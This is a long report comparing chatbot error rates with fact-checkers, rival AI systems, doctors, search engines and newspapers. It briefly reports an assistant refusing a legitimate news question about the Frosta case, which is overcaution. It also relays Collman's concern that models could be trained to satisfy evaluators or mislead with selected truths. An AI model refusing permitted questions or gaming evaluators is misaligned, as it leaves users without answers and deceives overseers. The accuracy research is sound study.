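However, the broadcasters treat some refusals as failures too. Their toolkit lists refusing a legitimate news question among the problems for developers to fix. NRK, the Norwegian broadcaster, objected when Copilot would not explain the Frosta case, an abuse case that was one of Norway's biggest recent stories. To never be wrong and never refuse a reasonable question, a model would have to know the answer to every reasonable question, which no fact-checker does. Letting the model decline therefore makes the standard achievable only if its defenders accept that some good questions will go unanswered. How many they should accept depends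 on how bad they think a refusal is compared with an error. The model must also be able to recognise which of its answers are doubtful.

### Making errors and being worse than the alternative

An audit can show that a model makes errors without showing that it is less reliable than what the reader would otherwise use. For example, in August Full Fact (2026) reported 39 major errors over five months by Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4. Its staff asked the models about images, videos and claims that they were already fact-checking, and judged the answers themselves. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, identified a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as genuine. Grok still did so after Full Fact had written its article about the picture.

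Full Fact found 39 major errors but didn't say how many questions it asked. That would be a very poor record in 100 answers, but in 4,000 the error rate would be about 1%. Full Fact also didn't report how members of the public would answer the same questions. They might have done badly, since fact-checkers tend to investigate claims that are already misleading people. The analysis is good evidence that these models sometimes endorse fakes, even after a public correction, but it can't show that a user would have done better by asking a friend.

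The EBU and BBC study does give a total, so it supports a more definite claim about errors. In mid-2025, about one in five answers that free assistants gave to common news questions contained a significant inaccuracy. The organisers concluded that assistants are "still not a reliable way to access and consume news". An error rate of one in five justifies that conclusion if "reliable" means safe to use without checking. But the study can't show that assistants are less reliable than the alternatives, because nobody tested a news site, a page of search results or a well-informed person on the same 30 questions.

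Some of those questions may have been difficult for people too. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant issues in 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, where the toll had kept changing, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Full Fact's benchmark and NewsBench also show that chatbots make errors on civic and news questions, but not that people would be better informed without them.

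The Tow Center's test comes closest to a comparison with an alternative. Its designers wanted to see how AI tools perform at "a task that is easily accomplished via a traditional search engine". They used only excerpts that Google could trace, so Google's success rate was 100% by construction. The test therefore supports the claim that, in early 2025, these tools were worse than an ordinary search at tracing such passages, but it probably overstates the gap for news excerpts in general. Choosing excerpts this way resembles adversarial selection, except that the researchers kept questions because a rival had answered them correctly. They also acknowledged that their queries might not reflect how people typically use the tools.

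*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), a British study, compared people who used chatbots with people who used the alternative, searching the internet for themselves. Political knowledge increased about equally in both groups, even though the chatbots may have made errors and a strict fact-checker might have failed many of their answers.

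## Comparing the model with what current AI could have recognised as false

In *Truthful AI*, Evans and colleagues argue that a model should be faulted only for negligent falsehoods, which are false statements that AI systems at the time could have recognised as too likely to be false. This standard compares the model with other AI systems rather than with an ordinary person or an idealised fact-checker, so it can be stricter than a human standard on some subjects and more lenient on others.

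### Why hold AI to a different standard from people

The pressures that keep people fairly truthful work less well on AI. Laws against lying often require an intention to deceive, and it is unclear whether a language model has intentions. People who lie may lose friends and customers, but losing its reputation need not deter a model, and the company that deployed it can plausibly call any particular falsehood an accident. A company that wants to deceive the public on a large scale needs employees to cooperate, and any of them might expose it, but it would not need accomplices if software did the lying.

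Evans and colleagues think stricter rules could make up for these weaknesses. Their argument is mainly about deception, and most chatbot errors are not lies in the ordinary sense. But they propose judging what a system states rather than why it states it, partly because it is very hard to establish what a model believes. A rule against recognisable falsehoods would therefore cover both lies and careless mistakes.

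High standards may also be easier for AI to meet than for people. Scientists and lawyers who speak in court have trained for years to avoid falsehoods, and they still make mistakes. In many fields AI has eventually made fewer errors than experts, so Evans and colleagues think AI could plausibly meet a standard too demanding for people. They admitted in 2021 that nobody yet knew how to build systems that consistently did so.

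Checking a model's statements should also be easier than checking a person's. A company can test a model before release and record everything it writes, and software can do much of the marking. Doing the same to a person would require constant surveillance. Evaluators who judge only truth also don't have to show that a falsehood harmed someone, which is often harder than showing that it was false. And restricting what a product may say threatens free speech and privacy much less than restricting what people may say.

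### Deciding whether a statement was too likely to be false

The test has two stages. In the first, evaluators decide whether the statement is unacceptably likely to be false, using everything anyone knows about the matter, including facts that emerged after the model answered.

The chance of being false that makes a claim unacceptable depends on the subject and on how confidently the model wrote. A claim with a 60% chance of being true might fail if the model stated it flatly, but would pass if the model said it was unsure. Evans and colleagues suggest penalising overconfident claims and allowing cautious ones on disputed questions, such as whether minimum wages reduce employment. A model can also decline to answer.

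### Deciding whether AI could have recognised the problem

A false statement is negligent only if an AI system could have recognised it as false at the time. Suppose a chatbot names a company's chief executive on Monday, and on Tuesday the company reveals that she resigned on Sunday. Evaluators can tell from Tuesday's announcement that the answer was false, but no AI system could have known this on Monday, so the chatbot was not negligent.

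The evaluators consider what the system could easily have looked up and what its developer should reasonably have given it. For example, Grok said a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant was genuine, even after Full Fact had written about it. If Grok had made this mistake before the article appeared, the evaluators would have judged it by whether other AI systems could have spotted the fake. Once the article was out, Grok could probably have found it by searching, so the mistake is much harder to excuse.

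Evans and colleagues describe two ways to judge what AI could have recognised as false. The simpler is to put similar systems in the same situation. They imagine an AI system that sells hats and claims the hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only UVB, a small part of the ultraviolet light that reaches the ground. If almost all other AI sales systems would say something much more truthful, or say that they don't know, the claim is negligent, whether or not a human shop assistant would have made the same mistake.

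The alternative is to build AI systems specifically for the comparison. Evaluators give statements an accuracy score between 0 and 1, which for a clear claim can be the probability that it is true. They then train a varied group of AI systems to predict these scores, and limit the group's computing resources so that it is a fair benchmark. If the evaluators and the benchmark both score a statement below a set threshold, it is a negligent falsehood. The example below uses invented scores and a threshold of 0.5.

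| Statement | Evaluators' score | Benchmark's score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hats block almost all ultraviolet light | 0.1 | 0.3 | Negligent falsehood |
| The chief executive is still in post (said on Monday) | 0.0 | 0.9 | False but not negligent |
| A surprising historical claim that is correct | 0.9 | 0.3 | Acceptable |

The historical claim passes even though the benchmark rates it as probably false, so a model is not penalised for being more accurate than the benchmark. Evans and colleagues add an exception for stated probabilities. If the evaluators put the chance of an event at 20% and the benchmark puts it at 70%, a model that gives 50% is not negligent, because it is closer to the evaluators' estimate than the benchmark is.

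A single benchmark of this kind could serve many fields because it only has to score claims about a product, such as hats, and doesn't have to sell the product. But evaluators may find it harder to score single statements consistently than to say which of two is more accurate.

### A standard that rises as AI improves

Under this test, a model's own limitations do not excuse its false statements. If they did, an unscrupulous company could escape blame by deploying a weak system, or one that merely seemed weak. Evans and colleagues therefore ask whether current AI in general could have recognised each statement as false.

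As AI improves, the standard will become stricter because evaluators will update the comparison systems, and they can also raise the threshold. In 2021, GPT-3 still generated the claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. If most comparable systems did the same, the claim was arguably not negligent then, but it would be now because current models can recognise it as false. A standard based on a similar person would hardly have changed since 2021.

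Evans and colleagues want to start with a lenient standard, partly because a strict one could make useful products too expensive to deploy. But where falsehoods could be especially harmful, they would consider requiring a minimum level of truthfulness, even if no system can meet it yet. Because that minimum would not depend on what current AI can do, someone would have to choose it on other grounds.

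### Shared blind spots and missing peers

Comparing AI systems with one another can excuse an error that they all make. For example, five models failed every closed-book question that the FACTS Leaderboard kept. If evaluators compared those five only with one another, and all five had answered confidently, none would count as negligent on any of the questions. But Gemini 3 Pro answered most of them correctly, so the verdict on the five would depend on whether the evaluators included a stronger system in the comparison.

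Sometimes even the strongest AI system does worse than a person, as on *TruthfulQA* in 2021. A model could then have made many errors that the human participant avoided and still not have counted as negligent, if other AI systems made the same errors. The negligence test would have been little help to someone deciding whether to ask the model or the person.

Evans and colleagues recognise part of this problem. Systems in one field may be built under similar incentives and so make similar false claims. For example, every hat seller's AI might exaggerate. They suggest that evaluators could build their own system for comparison, which would also help when a product is the first of its kind. But this would be expensive to repeat across many fields, and the evaluators would have to decide how much their system should prioritise truthfulness over other goals, such as selling hats.

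In a benchmark that combines scores from different developers' systems, mistakes peculiar to one system tend to cancel out, but mistakes common to all of them remain. Evans and colleagues say much the same about using groups of AI systems to supervise training, and suggest that people may have to correct the remaining biases. Evaluators could at least make shared blind spots visible by publishing two figures for each model, one for all its falsehoods and one for only the negligent ones, which current AI could have recognised as false. A large gap would mean that the model often made errors that current AI could not have recognised.

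### Who controls the evaluators

Whoever decides what counts as false gains some control over what AI systems tell people. Evans and colleagues take this danger seriously and mention the Ministry of Truth in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Politicians might appoint sympathetic judges, whose early verdicts could last for years as precedents or through AI systems they had approved.

Evaluators can also be biased without stating anything false. In an online discussion of Evans and colleagues' proposal, a commenter complained that fact-checkers had read a claim by Donald Trump strictly and called it false, but had read a comparable claim by Joe Biden loosely and called it an exaggeration. The commenter argued more broadly that fact-checkers have great discretion over which statements to check and how strictly to read them.

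To limit the damage from capture, Evans and colleagues would let AI systems express almost any opinion, even one that the evaluators would probably consider false, as long as it carries a suitable caveat. They want evaluators to rely on evidence rather than precedent and to reopen old judgements. They also suggest having several evaluating bodies, or a decentralised one like Wikipedia, though they concede that more bodies would raise the risk that someone captures at least one.

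A reply in another discussion of Evans and colleagues' proposal went further and suggested that people could opt in to truthfulness standards and choose among competing evaluators. This would make it harder for any one evaluator to act as a censor. But evaluators could then disagree about whether a statement was negligent, which would make models harder to compare.

The proposal's authors held an online question-and-answer session, *AMA on Truthful AI*, in October 2021. They said they expected some regulation of AI deception but did not yet have a particular rule they wanted to promote.

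### Truthful or merely credible

In a critique of the proposal, Joe Collman objects that evaluators can measure only whether a model is credible, meaning that it rarely makes statements they consider badly wrong. A company can therefore meet a standard meant to require truth by training its model to satisfy the evaluators. This matters most where the evaluators are mistaken. Collman worries particularly about false beliefs that nearly everyone cherishes, because a company whose model contradicted one would face a public outcry, and the evaluators might hold the belief themselves.

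The benchmark version of the negligence test is especially vulnerable to evaluators' mistakes, because the benchmark learns from their scores. If the evaluators wrongly reject a true statement, the benchmark may reject it too, and a model's true statement would then count as a negligent falsehood. This is not a reason to prefer a human comparison class, since every comparison of accuracy depends on a fallible checker.

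Collman also criticises the plan to make penalties rise steeply with how clearly false a statement is. An obvious falsehood may do less harm because fewer people believe it. Hardly anyone would accept that the United States has three billion people, but many might accept 370 million. He imagines a large error and a small one that are equally likely and would cause the same expected harm. The penalty for the large error is four times as high, and a developer can halve the chance of one error only by doubling the chance of the other. If *p* is the original chance of each, the expected penalties and harms, in units of the small error's penalty and of the harm from one error, are:

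- **Both errors equally likely:** penalty 4*p* + *p* = 5*p*, harm *p* + *p* = 2*p*
- **Large error half as likely, small error twice as likely:** penalty 2*p* + 2*p* = 4*p*, harm 0.5*p* + 2*p* = 2.5*p*

The developer reduces its penalty by a fifth and causes 25% more harm. Collman accepts that this exact case is unlikely, but thinks minimising penalties will not generally minimise harm. Evans and colleagues had considered a standard based on harm and rejected it because tracing each statement's effects would be difficult and expensive.

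Collman worries most about models that stand to gain by misleading people. Such a model could mislead using only carefully chosen truths, and users might be easier to fool because they knew the model had met a truthfulness standard. Evans and colleagues suggest that users ask follow-up questions, such as whether a knowledgeable third party would find the conversation misleading. The model would then have to admit that the conversation was misleading, refuse to answer or risk a negligent falsehood. Collman doubts that users would ask whenever they needed to, and thinks a capable system that knew a user in detail could predict when that user wouldn't ask.

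He grants that the case for such standards is clearest as long as most AI falsehoods are not deliberate manipulation. Most errors in the chatbot audits look unintentional, such as giving an outdated rule or a law that applies in only one part of the UK. His objections therefore weaken the negligence test more as a protection against manipulation than as a way to judge ordinary factual accuracy.

### What legal duties compare a model with

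Courts usually apply the legal concept of negligence to a company's conduct. In *Walters v OpenAI*, a man sued in the US state of Georgia after ChatGPT fabricated an allegation about him. The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because Walters had not shown that the company was at fault, even under the ordinary negligence standard, which asks whether it failed to take reasonable care (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). The court therefore compared OpenAI with a reasonably careful company and did not need to compare ChatGPT's error rate with anyone else's.

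Other American courts may take a similar approach. Software can't know that a statement is false in the way that defamation law has traditionally required. According to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*, courts may therefore consider whether a company was reckless in designing or deploying a model, or in failing to correct it after a complaint. They may soon have to decide, since a Delaware judge has allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to pursue a defamation claim against Google over its former chatbot, Bard (Claims Journal, July 2026).

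Legal negligence can differ from the kind that Evans and colleagues propose. A company might take every reasonable precaution and still release a model that makes a false claim almost every rival model would have avoided. The claim would be a negligent falsehood in their sense, even though a court might find that the company had not been negligent.

Two decisions outside the United States compared AI output with a company's other statements. In one, Air Canada's chatbot had promised a customer a discount that the airline later refused to honour. According to Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026), the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the court held the airline as responsible for the chatbot's words as for those on its website.

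Two publishers sued Google in Munich because an AI Overview had falsely linked them to fraudulent schemes. Search engines usually have some protection from defamation claims because their results link to other people's pages, according to ASIS International (2026), an association of security professionals. The judges instead treated the overview as a self-contained statement and ordered Google to stop spreading the false claims, Connor reported for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle. They also rejected Google's argument that users know not to trust AI blindly. The Georgia court, by contrast, found that the journalist who read ChatGPT's output in its case could not reasonably have taken it as fact. Google said it would appeal against the Munich ruling.

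European data protection law compares what a system says about a person with the facts about that person. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) describe a Norwegian user who asked ChatGPT about himself and was told he had murdered his children. Such an error is easy to condemn without a comparison class. But Li and colleagues think EU regulators rely too much on accuracy, because people may trust a more accurate model more than they should and miss its subtler distortions.

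Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, address some of those distortions. They use the term "careless speech" for plausible, confident answers that contain inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. Each answer may do too little harm for anyone to sue over, but together they could gradually degrade public knowledge. They found that EU law contains only limited duties to tell the truth, mostly for particular professions and institutions, and proposed a new duty for the companies that provide language models.

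Wachter and colleagues draw partly on the duties of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries, so their standard is closer to what we expect of a careful fact-checker than of an ordinary person. They propose that companies align their models with "ground truth" through open, democratic processes. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, where all three worked, this would require companies to disclose their training data and their models' limitations, and to build fact-checking and confidence scores into the answers.

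These requirements cover how companies build and explain their models, but they don't specify an acceptable error rate. The proposed duty is to minimise careless speech, so a regulator would still have to decide whether a company that had halved it could reasonably have done more. One obvious way to decide would be to compare the company's results with what other companies' models had achieved, which is close to the negligence test.

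## Comparing the model with the source a reader would otherwise use

The fourth view compares the model's error rate with that of the source the reader would otherwise have used. Without a chatbot, that reader might run a web search, read an encyclopedia article, phone a friend or wait for an appointment.

### The best available human

Every source makes some errors, so a reader deciding whether to use a model is choosing between it and the best other source available to her. Comparing the model with a colleague who gets only 2% of her questions wrong is useful only if she has such a colleague. The comparison can also count against the model. A model that answers questions about medicines more accurately than most people is still a poor choice for someone who can easily reach her sister, a pharmacist.

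Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, proposed a version of this test in October 2023 in *The Best Available Human Standard*, an essay in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He asks whether the best AI available at a particular time and place would solve a problem better than "the best available human that is actually able to help". His main examples concern advice rather than facts. An experienced co-founder would help a new entrepreneur more than GPT-4, the leading model at the time, but such people are hard to find and many would-be founders get no help. Many managers also have no coach. Mollick writes that "the Best Available Human is nobody" for many people who need education, health care or mental health support.

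He had only "hints and intuitions" that AI might pass the test in entrepreneurship and coaching, and he thought the models of 2023 could not yet do any of the other three well or safely.

A matched comparison gives the person and the model the same time and tools, while Mollick's test keeps the differences in both because they are part of the choice. The alternative may take three weeks to arrive or cost more than the reader can pay. It may also be a book, such as Gunn's *Domestic Medicine*, which was for patients without doctors and went through 234 editions in 90 years, according to *Get In and Go*. For an organisation, the alternative is often its existing procedure. The Bandwidth, a newsletter, reports that the American hospital group Mass General Brigham compares AI tools with its current workflow, in which clinicians sometimes make documentation errors about as often as the tools do.

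If a reader would otherwise have no one to ask, there is no other source whose error rate we can measure. But she must still decide, for example, whether to take a medicine, so the fair comparison is between the model and her own guess.

### Wikipedia, search engines and local clinicians

For many factual questions, readers would otherwise use Wikipedia. FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, used it as a comparator in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes PaperQA2, which uses language models to search for scientific papers, summarise the relevant passages and answer from them with citations. A second system, WikiCrow, combined several PaperQA2 answers into a Wikipedia-style article about a human gene. Each article took about eight minutes and cost $4.48 on average.

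FutureHouse used WikiCrow to generate articles on 240 genes that Wikipedia already covered, then shuffled together statements from both sets. Four experts graded 375 of the statements by checking whether the cited source supported each one, without knowing which set it came from. The source failed to support 13.5% of WikiCrow's statements and 24.9% of Wikipedia's. A further 3.5% of WikiCrow's statements and 13.6% of Wikipedia's had no citation.

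These rates don't measure how many claims were false, because a true sentence with the wrong footnote also failed. Graders were told to ignore whether other sources supported a statement. FutureHouse then sorted the failures itself and found that 12 of WikiCrow's statements (about 7% of those graded) and 26 of Wikipedia's (about 15%) contradicted their sources, went too far beyond them or had no support in them. Most of the other failed statements were probably supported by a different source in the same article.

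FutureHouse also left out every gene whose Wikipedia article was missing or only a stub. This was fair to Wikipedia, but it removed the cases closest to Mollick's "nobody". Only 3,639 of 19,255 protein-coding genes had a full article, so a reader would have found little or nothing on about four genes in five. WikiCrow might have been most useful for those genes, but it might also have been less accurate if scientists have published less about them.

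A biologist might ask a colleague instead. Skarlinski et al. gave nine people who had a PhD in biology or a related science, or were studying for one, questions whose answers appear only in the main text of recent papers. The participants had about a week, could use any online tool and their institutions' journal access, and earned more for correct answers. The researchers asked them not to use AI but could not enforce this. The participants were right on 73.8% of the questions they attempted, and PaperQA2 was right on 85.2%. However, PaperQA2 did not answer more than a fifth of the questions, and the two got about the same share of all questions right (67.7% for the participants and 66.0% for PaperQA2). Someone who switched from such a colleague to PaperQA2 would have received fewer wrong answers but gone without an answer more often.

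For everyday questions, the usual alternative is a search engine. Simmich, Ross and Russell (2025), in *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation*, randomly assigned 97 adults in Queensland, Australia, to use either Google or the free version of Microsoft Copilot. Participants had to find health services and benefits for people in invented scenarios, with a suggested limit of five minutes for each. Average accuracy was 68.2% with Copilot and 65.9% with Google. Copilot users did clearly better on two of the eight tasks. On one, 84% of them named the right service for aged care applications, compared with 58% of Google users. Fewer Copilot users found a correct helpline number (64% against 79%), but a gap of that size could be due to chance in such a small study.

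The marking probably favoured Copilot. Participants gained points for correct information and lost none for false information, and the median answer from a Copilot user was more than twice as long. But the researchers marked what people wrote after using each tool, rather than what the tool displayed. That suits a comparison with the source a reader would otherwise use, because readers can misunderstand a correct answer.

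Where clinicians are scarce, asking one can be expensive, and the answer can still be wrong. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026) used 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. Experts scored a sample of answers from five models and from local clinicians on 11 measures. The two best models, Gemini-2 and GPT-4o, averaged about 4.5 out of 5. The Borgen Project reports that all five models beat the clinicians on every measure and that a general practitioner's answer cost $5.43 on average. In Kenya, *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes* found that models' responses to written cases were more accurate and safer than clinicians', although the clinicians scored well on relevance to the local context. The models' responses cost less than two cents each,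 compared with $3.35 for the clinicians'.

Even these clinicians may be better than the source a community health worker would otherwise use. If she can't reach a clinician when she has a question, she must rely on her own judgement, and neither comparison included that.

### Doctors with unlimited time

OpenAI has repeatedly compared its models' answers with answers written by doctors. It worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create the 5,000 realistic medical conversations in the first version of its HealthBench test, from May 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that some doctors wrote responses unaided, while others edited a model's. Editing improved the responses of the September 2024 models, and the unaided doctors scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited responses from o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored the doctors' responses.

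OpenAI acknowledged that doctors don't normally write chat replies to patients. The marking covered communication and completeness as well as accuracy, so a doctor could lose marks for a correct but short reply.

*HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) gave doctors better conditions than the earlier version had. It used tasks like those clinicians bring to ChatGPT, such as questions about a patient's care or help with documentation. For each task, it compared the models with a doctor in the relevant specialty who had web access and unlimited time. The doctors scored 43.7, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and the same model in a product called ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8, about the same as the doctors, and Grok 4.20 scored lower, at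 36.1.

Hicks and colleagues deliberately included extra tasks that OpenAI's recent models found difficult, and doctors were trying to make a model fail in about a third of the tasks. Both choices probably helped the human side. But OpenAI designed the test of its own product. The scores are also not accuracy rates. ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0 on the benchmark, but when doctors tried it in their everyday work before its launch, they rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate.

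OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) described a comparison closer to a patient's choice, because it tested GPT-5.5 Instant, a model anyone could use for free. The doctors it was compared with again had unlimited time and the internet, but no AI. A separate panel of doctors rated the model's answers higher on criteria that included accuracy, and found that the model missed warning signs or failed to refer someone for care less often.

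Few patients can get a written answer from a doctor who has all afternoon to work on it. If a model's answers are better than that doctor's, they are probably also better than the hurried written replies most patients could hope for. But a doctor who sees a patient in person can also examine them and order a blood test, so this comparison doesn't show that a chatbot is better than an appointment.

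### Worse than a doctor, better than a search

Houston (2026) reported in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* that a fifth of the answers five chatbots gave in a test were "highly problematic". Whether a patient should still ask a chatbot depends on what other sources she could use.

Suppose that, on a hypothetical set of health questions, doctors are wrong 2% of the time, a model 6%, and people using a search engine 10%. The model makes three times as many errors as a doctor, so a patient who can easily see a doctor should do that. A patient who can't would otherwise have searched, and using the model reduces her chance of a wrong answer from 10% to 6%. Whether the model is accurate enough therefore depends on what each patient would otherwise use, even if both ask the same questions and get the same replies.

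The total benefit to patients depends on which of them switch to the model. In a group of 1,000 patients with one question each, 750 might be able to see a doctor and 250 might not.

| Who uses the model | Wrong answers, patients without a doctor | Wrong answers, patients with a doctor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Only patients without a doctor | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| The same, plus a third of those with a doctor | 15 | 25 | 40 |
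| Everybody | 15 | 45 | 60 |

If only the patients without a doctor use the model, it prevents ten wrong answers. If a third of the others also give up their doctor for it, it causes as many wrong answers as it prevents, and if more than a third do, it causes more than it prevents. A model can therefore leave patients as a whole worse informed even if it is better than the alternative for everyone without a doctor.

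### Giving up the better source

Mollick warned that if professionals were slow to work out where AI helps and where it fails, people might become so used to AI that they would ignore expert advice when it came.

There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment in which researchers gave ChatGPT-4.0 incomplete information, as people trying to diagnose themselves often do. Expert and lay evaluators both judged 31% of its 94 responses correct. But the researchers did not measure how often people were misdiagnosed or treated late, and the model is several generations old.

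Defenders of the view reply that a chatbot can also lead people to the better source. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, some patients said that chatbots had helped them prepare for consultations, although others hid their use of AI from doctors for fear of rejection. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions of an agent designed to prepare people for an appointment. Google's health app offered the study to 5,960 American adults. People who used an agent were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask than those who used the ordinary chatbot. However, the researchers surveyed them straight after the conversation, so the study didn't measure whether the agents made anyone more likely to see a doctor.

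A better test would give a randomly chosen group access to a model, let everyone consult whatever sources they liked, and count the errors in what each group believed. Simmich and colleagues measured something close to this, but they assigned each person a tool, so nobody could switch from a better source to a worse one.

### Poor alternatives and changing ones

Comparing a model with the alternative can also justify a bad product when the alternative is worse. In the invented example, a model that was wrong 9% of the time would still pass the comparison for patients who have no doctor. Its maker would have little reason to improve it, and a government might use the model as an excuse not to train more doctors.

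Mollick's wording answers part of this objection, because he asks about the best available AI. A model that is wrong 9% of the time fails his test if the patient could just as easily open one that is wrong 6% of the time. Before their Queensland study, Simmich and colleagues tried several AI search tools and found that all the paid ones were substantially more accurate than the free ones, but they could not afford subscriptions for every participant. Copilot's near-tie with Google therefore doesn't show how the best AI of the time would have compared.

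The rest of the objection seems right, but it concerns a patient's decision whether to use the model. She may sensibly use the worse model if she has nothing else. A regulator who applies the negligence test still faults its maker for errors that rival systems would have avoided, because the patient's lack of a doctor does not show that the company has done enough.

The comparison is also difficult because the alternative keeps changing. Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, describe AI-generated overviews as "a de facto standard in many search engines", so someone who compares a chatbot with a web search may be comparing two language models. If websites also fill with model-written text that repeats the models' mistakes, searching will become less accurate, and a chatbot could become more accurate than a web search without having improved.

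The alternative source can also improve, as Google search did for FutureHouse's biology questions. When FutureHouse gave people another round of the questions, several scored above 90% on sets where the earlier average had been 66.3%. Data-collecting websites had copied some of the questions from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and a Google search now returned the answers. FutureHouse discarded the affected results.

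Today's web is the right comparison for a reader deciding today whether to use a model, however good or bad the web has become. Measuring whether models are improving requires comparing them with a source that stays the same, such as an archived copy of Wikipedia.

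## How often people get facts wrong

Comparing a model's accuracy with that of a newspaper, an encyclopedia or a doctor requires measuring how often those sources are wrong. Researchers have measured errors in newspapers since the 1930s and in medical papers since the 1980s, and they have found more than most readers would probably expect. More recently, they have also given people and models the same task, which allows a much more direct comparison.

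### Newspaper stories checked by their sources

In 1936 Mitchell Charnley of the University of Minnesota clipped 1,000 items from three Minneapolis newspapers, mailed them to people named in the stories, and asked what was wrong. He found errors in 46% of 591 stories, according to a table of such studies that Jonathan Stray reproduces on his blog. Researchers repeated the exercise six times between 1965 and 1999 and found errors in 41% to 60% of stories.

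Scott Maier's *Accuracy Matters* (2005) is the largest of these studies. Maier sent 4,800 stories from 14 American daily newspapers to their sources, and 3,287 came back. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports that these sources found at least one factual error in 48% of the stories. They said they were misquoted in 21% of the stories, the headline was wrong in 15% and numbers were wrong in 13%.

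People often quote a higher figure from the same study, 61%, which includes "subjective" errors such as overemphasising one aspect of a story or leaving another out. These errors may matter a great deal to readers, but 48% is the better measure of how often newspapers print false information.

Sources know their own job titles and what they told the reporter, so they can spot errors that an outsider would miss. But they may also object to an accurate quotation that embarrasses them, and reporters often disagreed with them about what was an error. An early study found that sources were less critical of reporters they knew personally. The error rate was also high in an Irish study, described by Porlezza and colleagues, in which researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found errors in 29 of them, or 54%.

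Sources who had spotted an error may have been more likely to reply. Maier's rate of 48% would fall to 33% if every story whose sources didn't reply was free of errors, and rise to 64% if every one of them contained an error. The rate also varied between newspapers, from 42% to 57%. When Porlezza and colleagues used the same method, sources found factual errors in 60% of Swiss stories and 52% of Italian ones, although only 15% of the Italian sources replied.

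These are rates per story, and a story makes many claims. In a follow-up study of ten newspapers, Maier's sources found about one factual error per story on average. If a typical story makes 40 checkable claims, one error per story means about 2.5% of claims are false. The true figure could be higher, because sources can judge only the parts of a story they know about.

### Why published corrections miss most errors

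Counting the corrections that newspapers publish would miss nearly all the errors, though it would be much less work than writing to thousands of sources. Slate reported that in Maier's follow-up study about 69% of 3,600 sources replied, and they found 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. The newspapers had corrected 23 of those stories. Counting corrections would have put the share of stories with an error at about 1%, but the sources found errors in about half.

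The study assumed that the sources were right. Even if the sources were wrong about half of the 1,220 stories, and all 23 corrections were to stories in the other half, newspapers would have corrected fewer than 4% of the stories with errors.

Newspapers didn't know about most of the errors. In *Let's Talk*, a 2009 issue of the journalism magazine Nieman Reports, Maier writes that sources had complained about only 130 of the stories. Many who didn't complain thought the error was too small to bother with or expected a correction to do little good, and some feared that the newspaper would retaliate. Newspapers corrected only four of the 130 stories. In 2009 the Washington Post's ombudsman found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, some dating from 2004.

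The number of corrections also depends on how hard an organisation looks for errors. When National Public Radio, an American broadcaster, adopted a vigorous corrections policy, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years, presumably because of the policy rather than a drop in accuracy. A newspaper that publishes few corrections may be careful or may be ignoring complaints. This is a reason to doubt the assumption in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) that errors in correction notices are representative of human errors in general.

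### Wikipedia, Britannica and the experts who marked them

In December 2005 the journal Nature published a comparison of science articles from Wikipedia and the Encyclopaedia Britannica website. Its news staff sent 50 pairs of articles to experts without telling them which encyclopedia each article came from, and received 42 usable reviews. The staff counted 162 errors in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about 3.9 and 2.9 per article. Only eight of the errors, four in each encyclopedia, were serious, such as misinterpreting an important concept.

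An "error" could be a false statement, a misleading one or an important omission. Wikipedia's article on the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev had 19 errors, more than any other article. One was the claim that he was the 14th child in his family, when he was the 13th.

In *Fatally Flawed* (2006), Britannica's publisher demanded a retraction from Nature and complained that it had not checked its expert reviewers' claims. One reviewer had marked "Crotone" as a misspelling of an Italian town's name, though it is the preferred spelling. Others had listed as omissions material that Britannica's editors had deliberately left out of articles for general readers. Nature had also sent one reviewer only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids, then counted subjects covered in the rest of the article as omissions.

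Nature (2006) refused to retract its comparison. It admitted that it had not checked the reviewers' claims, but argued that their mistakes would have affected both encyclopedias equally because the reviewers didn't know which encyclopedia they were reading. It had used excerpts from both, and Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the reviewers' points.

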